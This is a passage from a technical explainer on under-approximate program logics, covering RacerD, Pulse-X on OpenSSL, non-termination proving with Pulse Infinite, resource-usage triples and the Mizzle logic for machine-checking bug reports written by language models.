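The last assumption matters most. Suppose two threads both run `if turn = me then x := x + 1`, where `me` is the thread's own number. Only the thread whose turn it is can change x, so the two never race. In the idealised language, both threads can enter the branch, so a report of a race between them counts as true. The theorem therefore guarantees only that every report is a real race in an over-approximation of the program that ignores its conditions. An incorrectness triple gives a stronger guarantee, because its proof has to respect the conditions on every branch.

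Gorogiannis and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that most of Facebook's product code prevents races with locks, and that the Android engineers had advised the team to concentrate on locks. Facebook's Litho library uses conditions to prevent races in some places, and such code can cause false alarms.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem is false for RacerD. It holds for a modified version called RacerDX, which is stricter about names. Suppose one method reads the field b.f of an object it receives, and another contains these two lines:

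```
b = new Bloop();
b.f = 239;
```

The second method writes to a new object that no other thread can access, so the two methods do not race, even though b.f appears in both. RacerD handles this example correctly by tracking new objects. RacerDX is stricter and reports a race only if it can show that each name refers to the same memory before and after the method runs.

Gorogiannis and colleagues ran RacerD and RacerDX on six open-source projects. On one project, each version made only two reports. On the other five, RacerDX made 10% to 57% fewer reports than RacerD. The researchers examined a sample of the reports that only RacerD had made, and all of them were real races that RacerDX had missed because of its guarantee.

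Facebook kept RacerD in production. Gorogiannis and colleagues say that the theorem is mainly meant to help people design analysers, rather than to give programmers a guarantee. RacerD's developers used it this way when they decided to assume that if only one thread can access an object, only that thread can access anything inside it. The assumption can hide races, which a verifier could not allow, but it usually holds in practice and reduces false alarms.

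### Pulse-X on OpenSSL

After RacerD, it was still unclear whether incorrectness logic could produce a useful tool or only explain existing ones. Le and colleagues built Pulse-X to find out. They tested it mainly on OpenSSL, because Infer had found bugs there in 2015, and looked for memory leaks and uses of null pointers.

They first ran Pulse-X and the current version of Infer on an old release, OpenSSL 1.0.1h, and checked which of the reported bugs the maintainers had since fixed. This let them calculate a fix rate without judging each report themselves. They then ran both tools on a test version of OpenSSL 3.0.0, which was current at the time.

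| OpenSSL version | Tool | Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.1h | Pulse-X | 26 | maintainers had fixed 19 (73%) |
| 1.0.1h | Infer | 80 | maintainers had fixed 39 (49%) |
| 3.0.0 | Pulse-X | 30 | 15 confirmed and fixed, 5 uncertain, 10 probably false |
| 3.0.0 | Infer | 116 | more than 40 probably false, the rest not fully checked |

On the old version, Pulse-X had the higher fix rate, but Infer found about twice as many bugs that maintainers had fixed. Both tools found only 8 of those bugs, so each missed many that the other found. Le and colleagues conclude only that Pulse-X's fix rate is good enough for the kind of use that Infer has, and do not claim that Pulse-X is better.

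Maintainers fixed all 12 null-pointer bugs that Pulse-X reported, but only 7 of the 14 memory leaks. Pulse-X applies its test for manifest errors to null-pointer bugs but not to leaks, so the difference suggests that the test works well, although 12 reports is a small sample. Four of the seven unfixed leaks were in procedures that OpenSSL had since removed, so maintainers could no longer fix them.

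Pulse-X also found 280 latent errors in the old version and did not report them. Le and colleagues inspected these and thought most were unlikely to occur in a whole program. Many were still in the code years later. But leaving out latent errors also meant leaving out some real bugs. Infer's reports in 2015 had led to 15 fixes. Pulse-X reported only 4 of those bugs and found another 5 but classified them as latent.

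One of the five was in a procedure that requests memory only if a counter is 0, then uses the memory without checking that the request succeeded. OpenSSL's main() calls this procedure with the counter at 0, so the error is manifest there. Pulse-X missed this because the call comes after 20 conditional statements and two loops, and the analyser reached its limit on disjuncts first.

Le and colleagues sorted the 30 reports for the newer version of OpenSSL and sent the maintainers only the 15 they believed were real bugs. The maintainers agreed with all 15. If the other judgements are also right, between 33% and 50% of the reports were false alarms, depending on the 5 uncertain ones. Google's limit is 10%. The 15 bugs were new, even though OpenSSL's developers regularly use Coverity, a commercial analyser.

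Results from UC-KLEE, a symbolic executor that can also start from any procedure, give a rough idea of how hard this is. On another version of OpenSSL, it found 5 real memory leaks and made 267 false leak reports, excluding 269 more from one part of the library.

Pulse-X took 4 minutes of computing time to analyse the 8,658 procedures in the old version of OpenSSL and 16 minutes for the 22,979 in the newer one. Across ten large programs, including these two, it took between 4 and 900 minutes each, and its speed was comparable to Infer's. The longest runs would be much too slow for code review, but an analyser that works on one procedure at a time needs to examine only the code that a change affects.

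### Pulse in production

Meta, formerly Facebook, develops a related analyser called Pulse for its own code. Le and colleagues report that Pulse adopted a slightly relaxed version of the test for manifest errors, which removed enough false alarms for Meta to turn on Pulse's null-pointer checks for codebases with millions of lines. The checks found tens of new bugs during code review, and developers fixed more than 80% of the reported issues.

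This figure does not show that the new logic beats the old heuristics. When Facebook publicly released Infer's code in 2015, it wrote that developers had recently been fixing around 80% of Infer's reports. Infer was then checking mainly mobile apps, so the two rates cover different languages and different bugs. Meta had kept the null-pointer checks switched off until Pulse adopted the test, which is stronger evidence that the test helps.

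Pulse has replaced the analysis Infer was originally based on. It became the default tool for memory errors in Infer 1.2.0, according to the changelog, and version 1.3.0, released in May 2026, removed the older engine. Pulse now also looks for uninitialised values, untrusted data that reaches sensitive code, and unnecessary copying in C++. Version 1.3.0 can analyse Python and Swift, and has experimental support for Rust and an experimental check for infinite loops. *Non-Termination Proving* (2025) describes a separate extension of Pulse for programs that never stop.

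The release notes for Infer 1.3.0 also list an option that lets Pulse merge several paths into one over-approximate description. An analyser that does this can track more paths, but the rules of incorrectness logic then no longer guarantee that its reports are true.

### A real bug that a maintainer called false

One of the 15 new bugs in OpenSSL was in a procedure that contains, in simplified form, these two lines:

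```
exc = app_malloc(size);
memset(exc, 0, size);
```

The first line requests memory, and the second fills it with zeros. Pulse-X inferred from the code of `app_malloc` that the function can return null, in which case the second line crashes. Le and colleagues reported the bug and proposed a null check between the two lines.

A maintainer replied that the report was a false alarm because `app_malloc` stops the program if it cannot get memory. Pulse-X includes in each report the chain of calls that leads to the error, so Le and colleagues could check which code it had analysed. OpenSSL had two procedures called `app_malloc`. The maintainer was thinking of the one in the main applications folder, but the chain led to the one in a folder of testing code, which returned null instead of stopping the program.

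The maintainer then accepted that the bug was real but chose a different fix, changing the second `app_malloc` so that it also stops the program. When Le and colleagues ran Pulse-X on the new code, it no longer reported the bug.

Something similar happened with a memory leak, almost three years old, in a 426-line procedure. The procedure creates a connection object, adds it to a list, and later frees everything on the list. If the list is null, the addition silently fails and the program never frees the object. A maintainer worried that the proposed fix might free the object twice, and suggested another. Pulse-X found that the maintainer's version still leaked. The original fix was safe because the library counts how many parts of the program are using each object.

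In both cases an expert on the code was wrong at first, and evidence that others could check settled the matter. A study that classified reports by developers' first replies would have counted the `app_malloc` report as a false alarm.

### Where false alarms still come from

Pulse-X can raise false alarms despite its true-positives theorem, because the theorem relies on a model of the program, a definition of failure, and assumptions about how other code uses the procedure being analyzed, any of which can be wrong.

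In one false alarm on OpenSSL, a procedure obtained a pointer to a long-lived object through three functions from a thread-management library. Pulse-X didn't have the functions' code, so it treated the result as an arbitrary new value and the object as local to the procedure. It then reported that some memory attached to the object would leak, but the rest of the program could still reach that memory.

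People can describe such functions to the tool by hand. Le and colleagues did this for OpenSSL's own memory allocator, which calls the standard one indirectly, in a way that Pulse-X could not follow. But there are too many libraries to describe them all, and a description can be wrong. The model's idealised arithmetic may also cause false alarms.

An analyser needs a specification, a list of what counts as a failure, but the programmer may have intended something on that list. In the RacerD study, many of Chord's alarms on one program were about races that seemed harmless, so they were real races but not necessarily bugs. Intention also matters in the `app_malloc` fix, which changed a program that crashed when memory ran out so that it stops deliberately instead. The user loses the program either way, but Pulse-X reports only the crash, because programmers often stop a program on purpose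 when it cannot usefully continue.

A procedure may fail only on calls that other code never makes. The test for manifest errors removes most reports of such failures, including one about a crash in OpenSSL's `file_ctrl` when its first argument is null. Some reports that depend on unrealistic conditions remain. For example, a C program can contain only one of the two versions of `app_malloc`, so the crash could happen only in programs built with the testing code. Sadowski and colleagues say that engineers ignore analysis tools partly because the tools report bugs that are possible in theory but do not occur in practice.

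All of Pulse-X's false alarms on OpenSSL involved unknown code, so suppressing every report that depended on such code would have eliminated them. But it would also have hidden 5 of the 15 confirmed bugs. Le and colleagues kept the reports and said the choice was a matter for engineers.

Meta's production tools tend to risk missing bugs to avoid false alarms. According to Infer's documentation, Pulse makes optimistic assumptions about unknown functions for this reason. Infer's *Releases* describe a similar change to RacerD, which now assumes that an unknown function returns an object that no other thread can access. If that assumption is wrong, RacerD may miss a race.

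## How can an analyser prove that a program never stops?

RacerD and Pulse-X look for bugs that occur at a definite point in a run. A program can also fail by running forever, which researchers call non-termination or divergence, and attackers exploit this to make services unavailable. In *Non-termination Proving at Scale*, Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024) counted 916 such bugs in a public database of security vulnerabilities for 2000 to 2022, including 4 from 2000 and 28 from 2022. One of them, in OpenSSL, let invalid parameters from a remote connection make a square-root calculation run forever.

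### Why no finite run is enough

A finite run can prove that a program crashes, but not that it diverges (runs forever). If the program halts on a given input, running it on that input will eventually show this, but "no amount of waiting can confirm non-halting", as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states.

Neither termination nor divergence is semi-decidable over all inputs. A program always terminates if, for every input, it stops after some number of steps. *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2014) uses the known result that deciding whether a program always terminates is strictly harder than the halting problem for a single input.

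No procedure can confirm divergence for every program that can diverge, or termination for every program that always terminates. Such a procedure could also confirm that M never stops, for every computation M that runs forever, which is impossible. For divergence, it would check a program that ignores its input and runs M, which can diverge exactly when M never stops. For termination, it would check a program that takes a number n and runs M for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped by then and stops otherwise. This program terminates on every input exactly when M never stops.

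### Returning to the same description

A tester can sometimes prove divergence by finding a repeated state. If a deterministic program returns to the same line with the same value in every variable, it will repeat the same steps forever. *EndWatch*, a testing technique, looks for such repeats. But it cannot find one here:

`x = 1; while (x) y++;`

In C, `while (x)` continues as long as x is not 0, and `y++` adds 1 to y. The loop never changes x, so it never ends. But y is different on every pass, so if integers can grow without limit, no state ever repeats.

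Raad and colleagues instead look for a description that repeats, which they call a repeating abstract state. The description "x = 1" covers infinitely many states, one for each value of y. Adding 1 to y leads from any of these states to another, so the program can always make another pass.

Their logic, UNTer, expresses this with a divergent triple [p] c [∞], which means that from every state in p, c has at least one run that never ends. The loop rule relies on a backward triple, which guarantees a suitable run from every state in its precondition. If ⟨p and b⟩ c ⟨p and b⟩ holds, then [p and b] while b do c [∞] follows. For the example, the proof takes four steps:

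| Step | Triple | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⟨x = 1⟩ y := y + 1 ⟨x = 1⟩ | the assignment does not change x |
| 2 | [x = 1] while x ≠ 0 do y := y + 1 [∞] | loop rule, from step 1 |
| 3 | ⟨true⟩ x := 1 ⟨x = 1⟩ | assignment |
| 4 | [true] x := 1; while x ≠ 0 do y := y + 1 [∞] | sequencing, from steps 3 and 2 |

The same method proves that a loop in Samba, a file-sharing program, can run forever. The loop reads data in chunks, takes each chunk's size from the data itself, and moves forward by that amount. If the first chunk has size 0, the position never changes and the loop keeps reading the same chunk. The repeating description is that the position is 0, the first chunk has size 0 and there is still data to read. Samba's developers fixed the bug by returning an error for a chunk of size 0.

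### Why the return path must be under-approximated

Verifiers also analyse a loop until their description of its states stops changing, but because they over-approximate, this does not prove that the loop runs forever. For example, `while (x > 0) x--` subtracts 1 from a positive x until it reaches 0. Suppose a verifier records only the sign of x. It starts the loop with "x > 0" and has "x ≥ 0" after one pass. The states that pass the loop test satisfy "x > 0" again, so the description has repeated, yet every run of the loop ends. The description covers all the states that enter the loop body, but not all of them lead to another pass. From x = 1, one pass gives x = 0, and the loop stops.

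An ordinary incorrectness triple fails on this loop for a different reason. The triple [x > 0] x := x − 1 [ok: x > 0] is true because the assignment can reach any positive number v from v + 1. Chaining such triples proves that the loop can make any number of passes, but each longer run needs a larger starting value, and every run ends. The backward triple ⟨x > 0⟩ x := x − 1 ⟨x > 0⟩ is false because x = 1 leads to 0, so UNTer's loop rule does not apply.

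Raad and colleagues proved that UNTer is sound and complete. For completeness, p can be the set of all states from which the loop can run forever. After the first pass of an infinite run, the rest of the run is still infinite, so the state is still in p. This does not contradict the undecidability results, because a person or a tool still has to find p. Such sets are called recurrence sets, and Ashutosh Gupta and colleagues used them in 2008 to find infinite loops. With UNTer's triples, an analyser can analyse each procedure separately, and a version with separation logic handles pointers.

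### Building it into Pulse

The resulting tool, Pulse Infinite, extends Pulse. When Pulse discards a result, it also discards the matching presumption, so its triples can serve as backward triples.

Each time the analysis returns to the start of a loop, Pulse Infinite compares the conditions on the current path, including the loop's own test, with those from earlier visits. If they are the same, it reports an infinite loop. It ignores other values, such as y in the example, because changes in them would make repeated visits look different. Comparing conditions required changing how Pulse stores them. For example, if a program sets i to 0 and then loops while i < 20 without changing i, Pulse would normally delete the test as obviously true, leaving nothing to compare.

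Pulse Infinite gives up on a loop if it finds no repetition within k passes. With k at its default of 3, it found 14 of the 15 benchmark bugs that it found with k at 20. On OpenSSL, raising k from 3 to 20 increased the number of alerts from 12 to 27 and the running time from 1 minute 26 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds. *Non-Termination Proving* describes such increases in alerts as moderate, but classifies only the 12 alerts from the default setting, so it is unclear how many of the additional alerts are bugs.

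Procedures can also call each other forever. In this example, [p] is the contents of the memory cell at p:

```
f(x, y):  z := malloc(); if z != null then { g(x, y); free(z) }
g(p, q):  if [p] > [q] then h(q, p)
h(u, v):  f(v, u)
```

Suppose the analysis starts with f. It needs a summary of g, which needs a summary of h, which calls f again. Since the analysis of f is unfinished, Pulse Infinite records in the summary of h that h(u, v) calls f(v, u). It then works back through the callers. Because g(p, q) calls h(q, p), g(p, q) leads to f(p, q) whenever [p] > [q]. Because f(x, y) calls g(x, y), f(x, y) leads back to f(x, y) whenever [x] > [y].

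After two swaps, the arguments are back in their original order. Pulse Infinite also checks that the memory reachable from x and y is unchanged, and then reports an infinite recursion. The frame rule lets it ignore the extra cell that f allocates in each round. On a real computer, such a program often runs out of stack space and crashes.

### The results on 50 million lines

Raad and colleagues first tested the tool on 44 small programs. It found divergence in 15 of the 40 that can diverge and raised no false alarms. DynamiTe, a leading tool for small programs, found it in 19 but raised 4 false alarms. Only four of the 44 programs always terminate, so there were few opportunities for false alarms.

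The 2025 evaluation covered 23 open-source projects with 50.1 million lines of code. Pulse Infinite analysed the Linux kernel, which accounts for 26 million of those lines, in 10 minutes 35 seconds. It raised 280 alerts about loops and 7 about recursion. The table gives the totals and some of the largest contributors.

| Project | Alerts | Bugs | Intended infinite loops | Remaining alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
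| OpenSSL | 12 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Linux kernel | 22 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| BDE | 17 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Comdb2 | 48 | 3 | 7 | 38 |
| Wireshark | 63 | 3 | 0 | 60 |
| All 23 projects | 287 | 39 | 36 | 212 |

*Non-Termination Proving* reports 203 false positives in its text, but subtracting the bugs and intended loops from the alerts in its table leaves 212. On either count, more than 70% of the alerts were false, compared with Google's limit of 10% for checks in code review. The paper calls the number very small for the scale of the experiment, which works out to about one false alarm per 240,000 lines. A research team can review that many false alarms by hand, but a developer would find a bug in only about one alert in seven.

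The proofs of divergence for the 36 intended loops are correct. A server thread that waits for the next event, for example, is supposed to run indefinitely. Some of the bugs are a matter of judgement. A function in the cryptography library CryptoPP keeps requesting memory until a request succeeds, so it runs forever only if every request fails. Raad and colleagues proposed stopping after ten failures. A bug in the multimedia tool MP4Box is clearer. A loop over the points of a drawing moves to the next point only if the current one has one of four known types, so any other type makes it repeat forever.

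### What the theorem guarantees

UNTer has a no-false-positives theorem, but like the one for Pulse-X, it depends on correct information about the program. *Non-Termination Proving* attributes the false alarms to library functions the tool does not analyse and starting conditions it does not capture. Suppose a loop waits for an unknown function to return 1. If the analyser assumes that the function can return anything, it can prove that the loop may run forever, even if the real function always returns 1 by the third call. Unknown code may be a bigger problem for proving non-termination than for finding crashes, because a crash can depend on a single unexpected result, whereas this proof depends on an unexpected result on every pass through the loop.

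Fathi, Unno and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Termination and Non-termination Analysis of C Programs with Bit-Precise Bounded Semantics* that Pulse Infinite also does not model integers of limited size. UNTer can prove that `while (x >= 0) x++` runs forever, which is true if integers are unlimited. But in Java, x eventually passes the largest integer and becomes negative, which ends the loop.

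Fixed-width integers can also cause divergence that the model misses. In one of Fathi and colleagues' examples, a 16-bit counter s increases as long as s < start + length. C computes the sum with more bits, so if the sum exceeds 65,535, the counter wraps around to 0 before reaching it and the loop never ends. Their tool, Athena, models machine integers and gave no wrong answers on 105 simplified programs based on real bugs, though it settled only 61% of them. It took an average of 211 seconds per program, while Pulse Infinite analysed the whole Linux kernel in about three times that.

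At Meta, the recursion check ran during code review on hundreds of millions of lines of Hack, a variant of PHP. Within a few weeks it stopped tens of endlessly recursive functions from entering the codebase, with virtually no false positives. Most involved several methods, usually two or three, calling each other. Hack has complicated rules for deciding which method a call refers to, so programmers can create such cycles by accident. The check was much less precise on the open-source projects, where only one of its seven alerts was a bug.

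The theorem does not limit how often its assumptions fail, so precision could be very high or very low and has to be measured on the code in question.

### Checking an infinite run

Although an infinite run is endless, its witness can be finite. Ádám, Ayaziová and colleagues (2025), in *Non-termination Witnesses and Their Validation*, propose a format that describes a path into a cycle and then the cycle itself. Their example starts with any integer i:

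`while (i > 0) { if (i != 5) i = i - 1; }`

If i starts at 5 or more, it falls to 5 and stays there. A checker follows the witness by reaching the loop with i = 5 and then repeatedly returning to it. In tests, six tools produced 1,379 witnesses, and independent checkers confirmed 1,317 of them. Symbiotic produced nearly half of the witnesses, 658. One checker confirmed all of Symbiotic's witnesses, but no other checker confirmed more than 241 of them.

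In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked language models for similar witnesses on 2,328 C programs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted termination almost as well as the best specialised tool when they answered ten times and abstained unless all ten agreed. But when they correctly identified a program that can run forever, a checker accepted their witness only about 41% of the time. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but did not describe a valid infinite run.

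On 40 short programs, Claude did better when asked for a condition describing the inputs that cause divergence. It gave the exact condition on its first attempt 87% of the time. Sultan and colleagues counted a narrower condition as wrong, even if every input it covered caused divergence. In under-approximate reasoning, such a condition would be enough to prove the bug.

### Proving that a program can be expensive

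A program that always stops can still use too much time or memory. Many analyses calculate an upper limit on its use of resources, which may be far too high, while tests measure the cost only for particular inputs. Jin and Wang (2025), in *A Program Logic for Under-approximating Worst-case Resource Usage*, instead prove that a program can use at least a certain amount. In their example, `tick n` uses n units of a resource:

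`if x = 42 then (tick 2; x := 0) else tick 1`

A forward triple proves that the program can end with x = 0 after using at least 2 units. A backward triple identifies x = 42 as an input that causes this resource use. Proving divergence requires backward triples, but both kinds are sound for resource use.

An analyser can also combine the triples. Suppose one triple shows that the first half of a program can start with 10 units and end with none, and another shows that the second half can start with 5 and end with none. Adding 5 units to both sides of the first triple makes it end with the 5 that the second half needs, so together they show that the whole program can use 15. If the amounts used depend on the state, the intermediate states must match too.

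Another kind of triple covers peak use, because programs can return resources such as memory. A program that takes one unit and then gives it back has a net use of zero but a peak use of one. Jin and Wang checked their soundness and completeness proofs in the proof assistant Rocq and tried a prototype checker on four case studies, including sorting algorithms. They plan to automate the method by connecting it to tools such as Pulse.

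## Can a proof show that a bug reported by an AI is real?

Pulse-X and similar analysers follow fixed rules, so researchers can prove what those rules guarantee. Language models such as Claude now find serious bugs too, but nobody knows how to prove that a language model reports only real ones. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) proposes checking each report instead. The model must prove in an incorrectness logic that the bug can occur, and a proof assistant checks the proof.

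### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, saw the quality of AI-written bug reports change quickly in 2026. The project used to pay a bounty to people who reported security vulnerabilities, and during 2025 it received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

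Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that worthless reports had stopped being a problem by April. The curl project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and almost all involved AI. About 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox and many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. In September, an Anthropic researcher used the company's AI scanner to find one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time.

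Maintainers still reject most reports, but now often because the bug is real but isn't a vulnerability. In November 2026, Anthropic sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities from the same scanner, along with code to reproduce them. The maintainers decided that 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and 3 were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The maintainers had recently raised their threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why they counted so few.

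Moine and colleagues cite the end of curl's bounty as evidence that false alarms from language models overwhelm developers. That was true of curl in January, but by November 41 of the 45 reports described real problems. A proof that the reported behaviour can occur would not have helped with the 36 ordinary bugs, because the disagreement was about how much the behaviour mattered, not whether it occurred.

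### Three ways to check a report

The simplest check is to ask a model whether the report is right. Moine and colleagues say that developers often ask several models to examine a report, but that this offers no guarantee. A scan of curl by Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, shows that findings labelled "confirmed" can still be wrong. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes a report on 178,000 lines of code that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, each supposedly verified by a second look at the source code. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and classified another as an ordinary bug. The other three were behaviours that curl's documentation already described.

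A model's accuracy on known bugs may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes BugStone, a tool that uses a model to work out, from the fix for one bug, which rule the faulty code broke. The model then checks whether other uses of the same function break that rule. On a set of bugs that developers had already fixed, 92.2% of BugStone's reports were correct. On the Linux kernel, BugStone made 22,568 reports. Wu and colleagues checked 400 by hand and confirmed 246, or 62%.

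A stronger check is to run the program and watch it fail. Anthropic concentrated its early searches on errors that corrupt memory because a crash, or a tool that checks each memory access while the program runs, can confirm them. A mistake in a program's logic is harder to confirm this way because the program may keep running normally.

In Anthropic's larger search of open-source software, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate bugs by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, trying to reproduce each one, and judged 94.2% to be real. The programme prioritises more severe findings, so the rate may differ for the unreviewed candidates. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check.

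Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is not a fix rate. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 629 had patches by November. That number will probably grow because patches take time, so it doesn't yet show how many of the findings developers consider worth fixing.

The third check is a machine-checked proof. Unlike a test, a proof does not depend on how often the failure happens, and it can cover behaviour that a library's specification permits but its current code never produces.

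| Check | What a positive result establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A second model's opinion | a model found the report convincing | the failure may be impossible |
| A reproducing test | this version of the program failed in this run | the test may misuse the program, or the failure may not matter |
| A machine-checked proof | some run fails, given a formal model of the language and the stated assumptions | the model or an assumption may not match the real program, or the failure may not matter |

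A passing test gives little information about a bug that depends on timing. Programmers can replay a rare failure every time by using a controlled scheduler, which fixes the order in which threads take their steps. But Moine and colleagues point out that the replay applies only to the current code of every component involved.

### Why analysers take one thread at a time

Raad, Berdine and colleagues published concurrent incorrectness separation logic (CISL) in 2022. They designed it for analysers such as RacerD, which examine each thread separately. It distinguishes three kinds of bug:

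- **Local bugs** occur whatever the other threads do. For example, a thread writes through a null pointer.
- **Data-agnostic bugs** depend on timing, but not on information passing between threads. For example, one thread frees a memory cell just before another writes to it.
- **Data-dependent bugs** occur because one thread reacts to what another has written. For example, a thread crashes only if it reads a 1 that another thread has stored.

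CISL can detect local and data-agnostic bugs. Its successor, concurrent adversarial separation logic (CASL), appeared in 2023 and also covers data-dependent bugs. CASL was originally meant for security flaws, and represents an attacker as a thread running alongside the vulnerable program. A CASL proof about one thread may assume that other threads take certain actions, and it records the order of those actions.

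Working on one thread at a time suits an analyser because it is not told which order of steps is faulty, and there are usually far too many orders to try. Someone who reports a bug can say which order causes it, so a checker only has to follow that order, switching between threads at the right moments. CISL allows this only as a fallback and only at certain points in the program, while CASL requires the extra assumptions and records.

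Nobody has shown that either logic is complete, so a real bug might have no proof in either. Both also use a simple language without functions. Moine and colleagues designed Mizzle to follow any order of steps in programs written in a large part of OCaml 5, a language that companies and researchers use.

### A stack that loses a value

Their main example is a stack, a list from which programs remove the most recently added value first. To push a value is to add it, and to pop one is to remove it. Several threads share the stack. In simplified form, the faulty procedure is:

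```
push(t, v):
    old := read(t)
    new := v followed by old
    if not compare_and_set(t, read(t), new) then push(t, v)
```

The operation `compare_and_set(t, expected, new)` replaces the contents of t with `new` only if they match `expected`. No other thread can act between the comparison and the replacement. The procedure reads t a second time and uses that value as `expected`, when it should use `old`, the value from the first read. If another thread changes the stack between the two reads, the comparison can still succeed, and the procedure then overwrites that change. Comparing t with `old` would make the procedure start again.

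Suppose thread A pushes 1 and thread B pushes 2, and each then pops a value and checks that it got one. Each thread pops only after its own push, so neither should find the stack empty. The following order of steps makes A's check fail:

| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the empty stack and prepares the list [1] | empty |
| 2 | B reads the empty stack and prepares the list [2] | empty |
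| 3 | A reads the stack again, finds it still empty, and stores [1] | [1] |
| 4 | B reads the stack again, finds [1], and replaces it with [2] | [2] |
| 5 | B pops 2, and its check succeeds | empty |
| 6 | A finds nothing to pop, and its check fails | empty |

On a computer with eight cores, Moine and colleagues often needed more than a thousand runs to see this failure.

### Proving that the check can fail

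In Mizzle, the proof starts from this claim, where ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left:

thread(main, client) * remaining(stuck) ⊢ goal

The first assertion means that the main thread is about to run the test program, which creates the stack and starts the second thread. The second assertion means that the prover still has to show that the program can reach a state in which some thread is stuck. A thread is stuck if it has not finished but cannot take another step, which is what happens in Mizzle when a check fails.

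"Goal" is defined recursively. It holds if the prover has nothing left to show, or if the program can take *some* step to a state in which goal holds, with only finitely many steps allowed. Because one suitable step is enough, the prover can choose which thread moves and ignore the other possibilities, while a verifier would have to consider them all.

By step 4 in the table, just after B's second read, the claim has become:

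thread(B, compare_and_set(t, [1], [2])) * thread(A, pop and check) * t ↦ [1] * remaining(stuck) ⊢ goal

The expected value, [1], matches the contents of t, so the rule for a successful comparison applies and changes t ↦ [1] to t ↦ [2]. (This leaves out some bookkeeping about what B does next.) The rule involves only B and the cell at t, and everything else stays the same. The prover continues until A's check fails, then uses that failure to show that a thread is stuck, which completes the proof.

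Mizzle's rules let a proof describe only the threads and memory that each step touches, as the frame rule does in separation logic. Replaying the run directly in a formal model of OCaml would instead require describing every thread and the whole memory at every step. A Mizzle proof can also use a library function's specification without going through the function's code, and a single proof can cover many inputs, such as every array with at least two elements.

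Moine and colleagues proved two theorems about Mizzle in the proof assistant Rocq:

- **Soundness:** if the starting claim has a proof, the program has a run that reaches a stuck state.
- **Completeness:** if the program has such a run, the starting claim has a proof, provided that the program's text contains no fixed memory addresses. Valid OCaml programs cannot contain them.

The condition about addresses is needed because a prover cannot choose where new memory goes. The rules supply an unspecified new address, and the proof has to work whatever that address is.

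Completeness means that a proof of a real bug exists, but a language model still has to find it. A sound proof shows that a single failure is reachable, and Zilberstein and colleagues argued that a bug report needs only that.

### Blaming the stack instead of its user

The check fails in a test program, but the bug is in the stack. A better proof would show that the stack violates its specification. A common specification for shared data structures is linearizability, which requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single moment between its call and its return.

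The stack violates this requirement. Suppose two threads push 1 and 2 at overlapping times, and both pushes finish. One pop then returns 2, and the next finds the stack empty. No order of the four operations would produce these results on a correct stack, because two completed pushes leave two values to pop.

To prove such a violation, Mizzle runs the data structure with a "most general client", a program that starts any number of threads, each performing one operation, and records every call and return. The client can use the structure only through its public operations, which rules out invalid bug reports caused by a test interfering with the structure's internal data, as an ordinary reproducing test might.

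The claim that no order explains the results concerns only one finite record, so Rocq can check every possible order. The proof does not have to cover every run of the program.

### Tests with Claude Opus 5.5

Moine and colleagues tested whether a language model could write these proofs. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a guide to Mizzle, a worked example and access to Rocq. In the first group of tests, Claude had to prove that OCaml versions of examples from a standard collection each contained a data race. For the second group, the researchers put mistakes into well-known data structures, and Claude had to prove that the results were not linearizable.

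| | Data races | Faulty data structures |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 34 | 23 |
| Length of each program | 4–44 lines | 24–62 lines |
| Length of each proof | 23–129 lines | 81–156 lines |
| Average cost per program | $0.43 | $0.71 |
| Highest cost for a program | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Successful runs | 102 of 102 | 69 of 69 |

Claude tried each program three times and succeeded every time. The researchers checked that it had not changed the statement it had to prove or added its own assumptions. They chose 22 of the race programs and 8 of the data structure programs after finishing the guide, so the results do not depend only on the examples used to develop it. The later data structure programs cost more, partly because some used features that the guide did not mention.

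In one example, a program fills an array with positions and then uses them to update a second array in parallel. Iteration 0 updates positions 521 and 533, and iteration 5 also updates position 533, which causes a race. To prove this, Claude had to keep track of the first position, 521. A loop invariant that recorded only which cells existed did not include that number. In all three runs, Claude stepped through the first iteration exactly and used the invariant for the rest, where the precise values no longer mattered.

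The researchers also ran each of the 34 race programs 100 times with ThreadSanitizer, a tool that looks for races while a program runs. It found races in 31 of the programs, though in two of these it found them in fewer than 5% of runs. In one of the other three programs, the race could occur only during a very short interval, which usually ended before the second thread started.

In a harder test, Moine and colleagues asked an agent, a model that can use tools and work through a task by itself, to look for unknown bugs in Saturn, a library of OCaml data structures for concurrent programs. The agent found two, wrote a script that reproduced them, and proved in Mizzle that both were real. The researchers reported them to Saturn's developers.

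The first bug affects a queue with limited space. While one thread is adding an item, another can check whether the queue is full and get a false result even though it is full. The second affects the function that counts the items in two other data structures. The function can include a removal but miss the insertion before it, and so return the wrong number.

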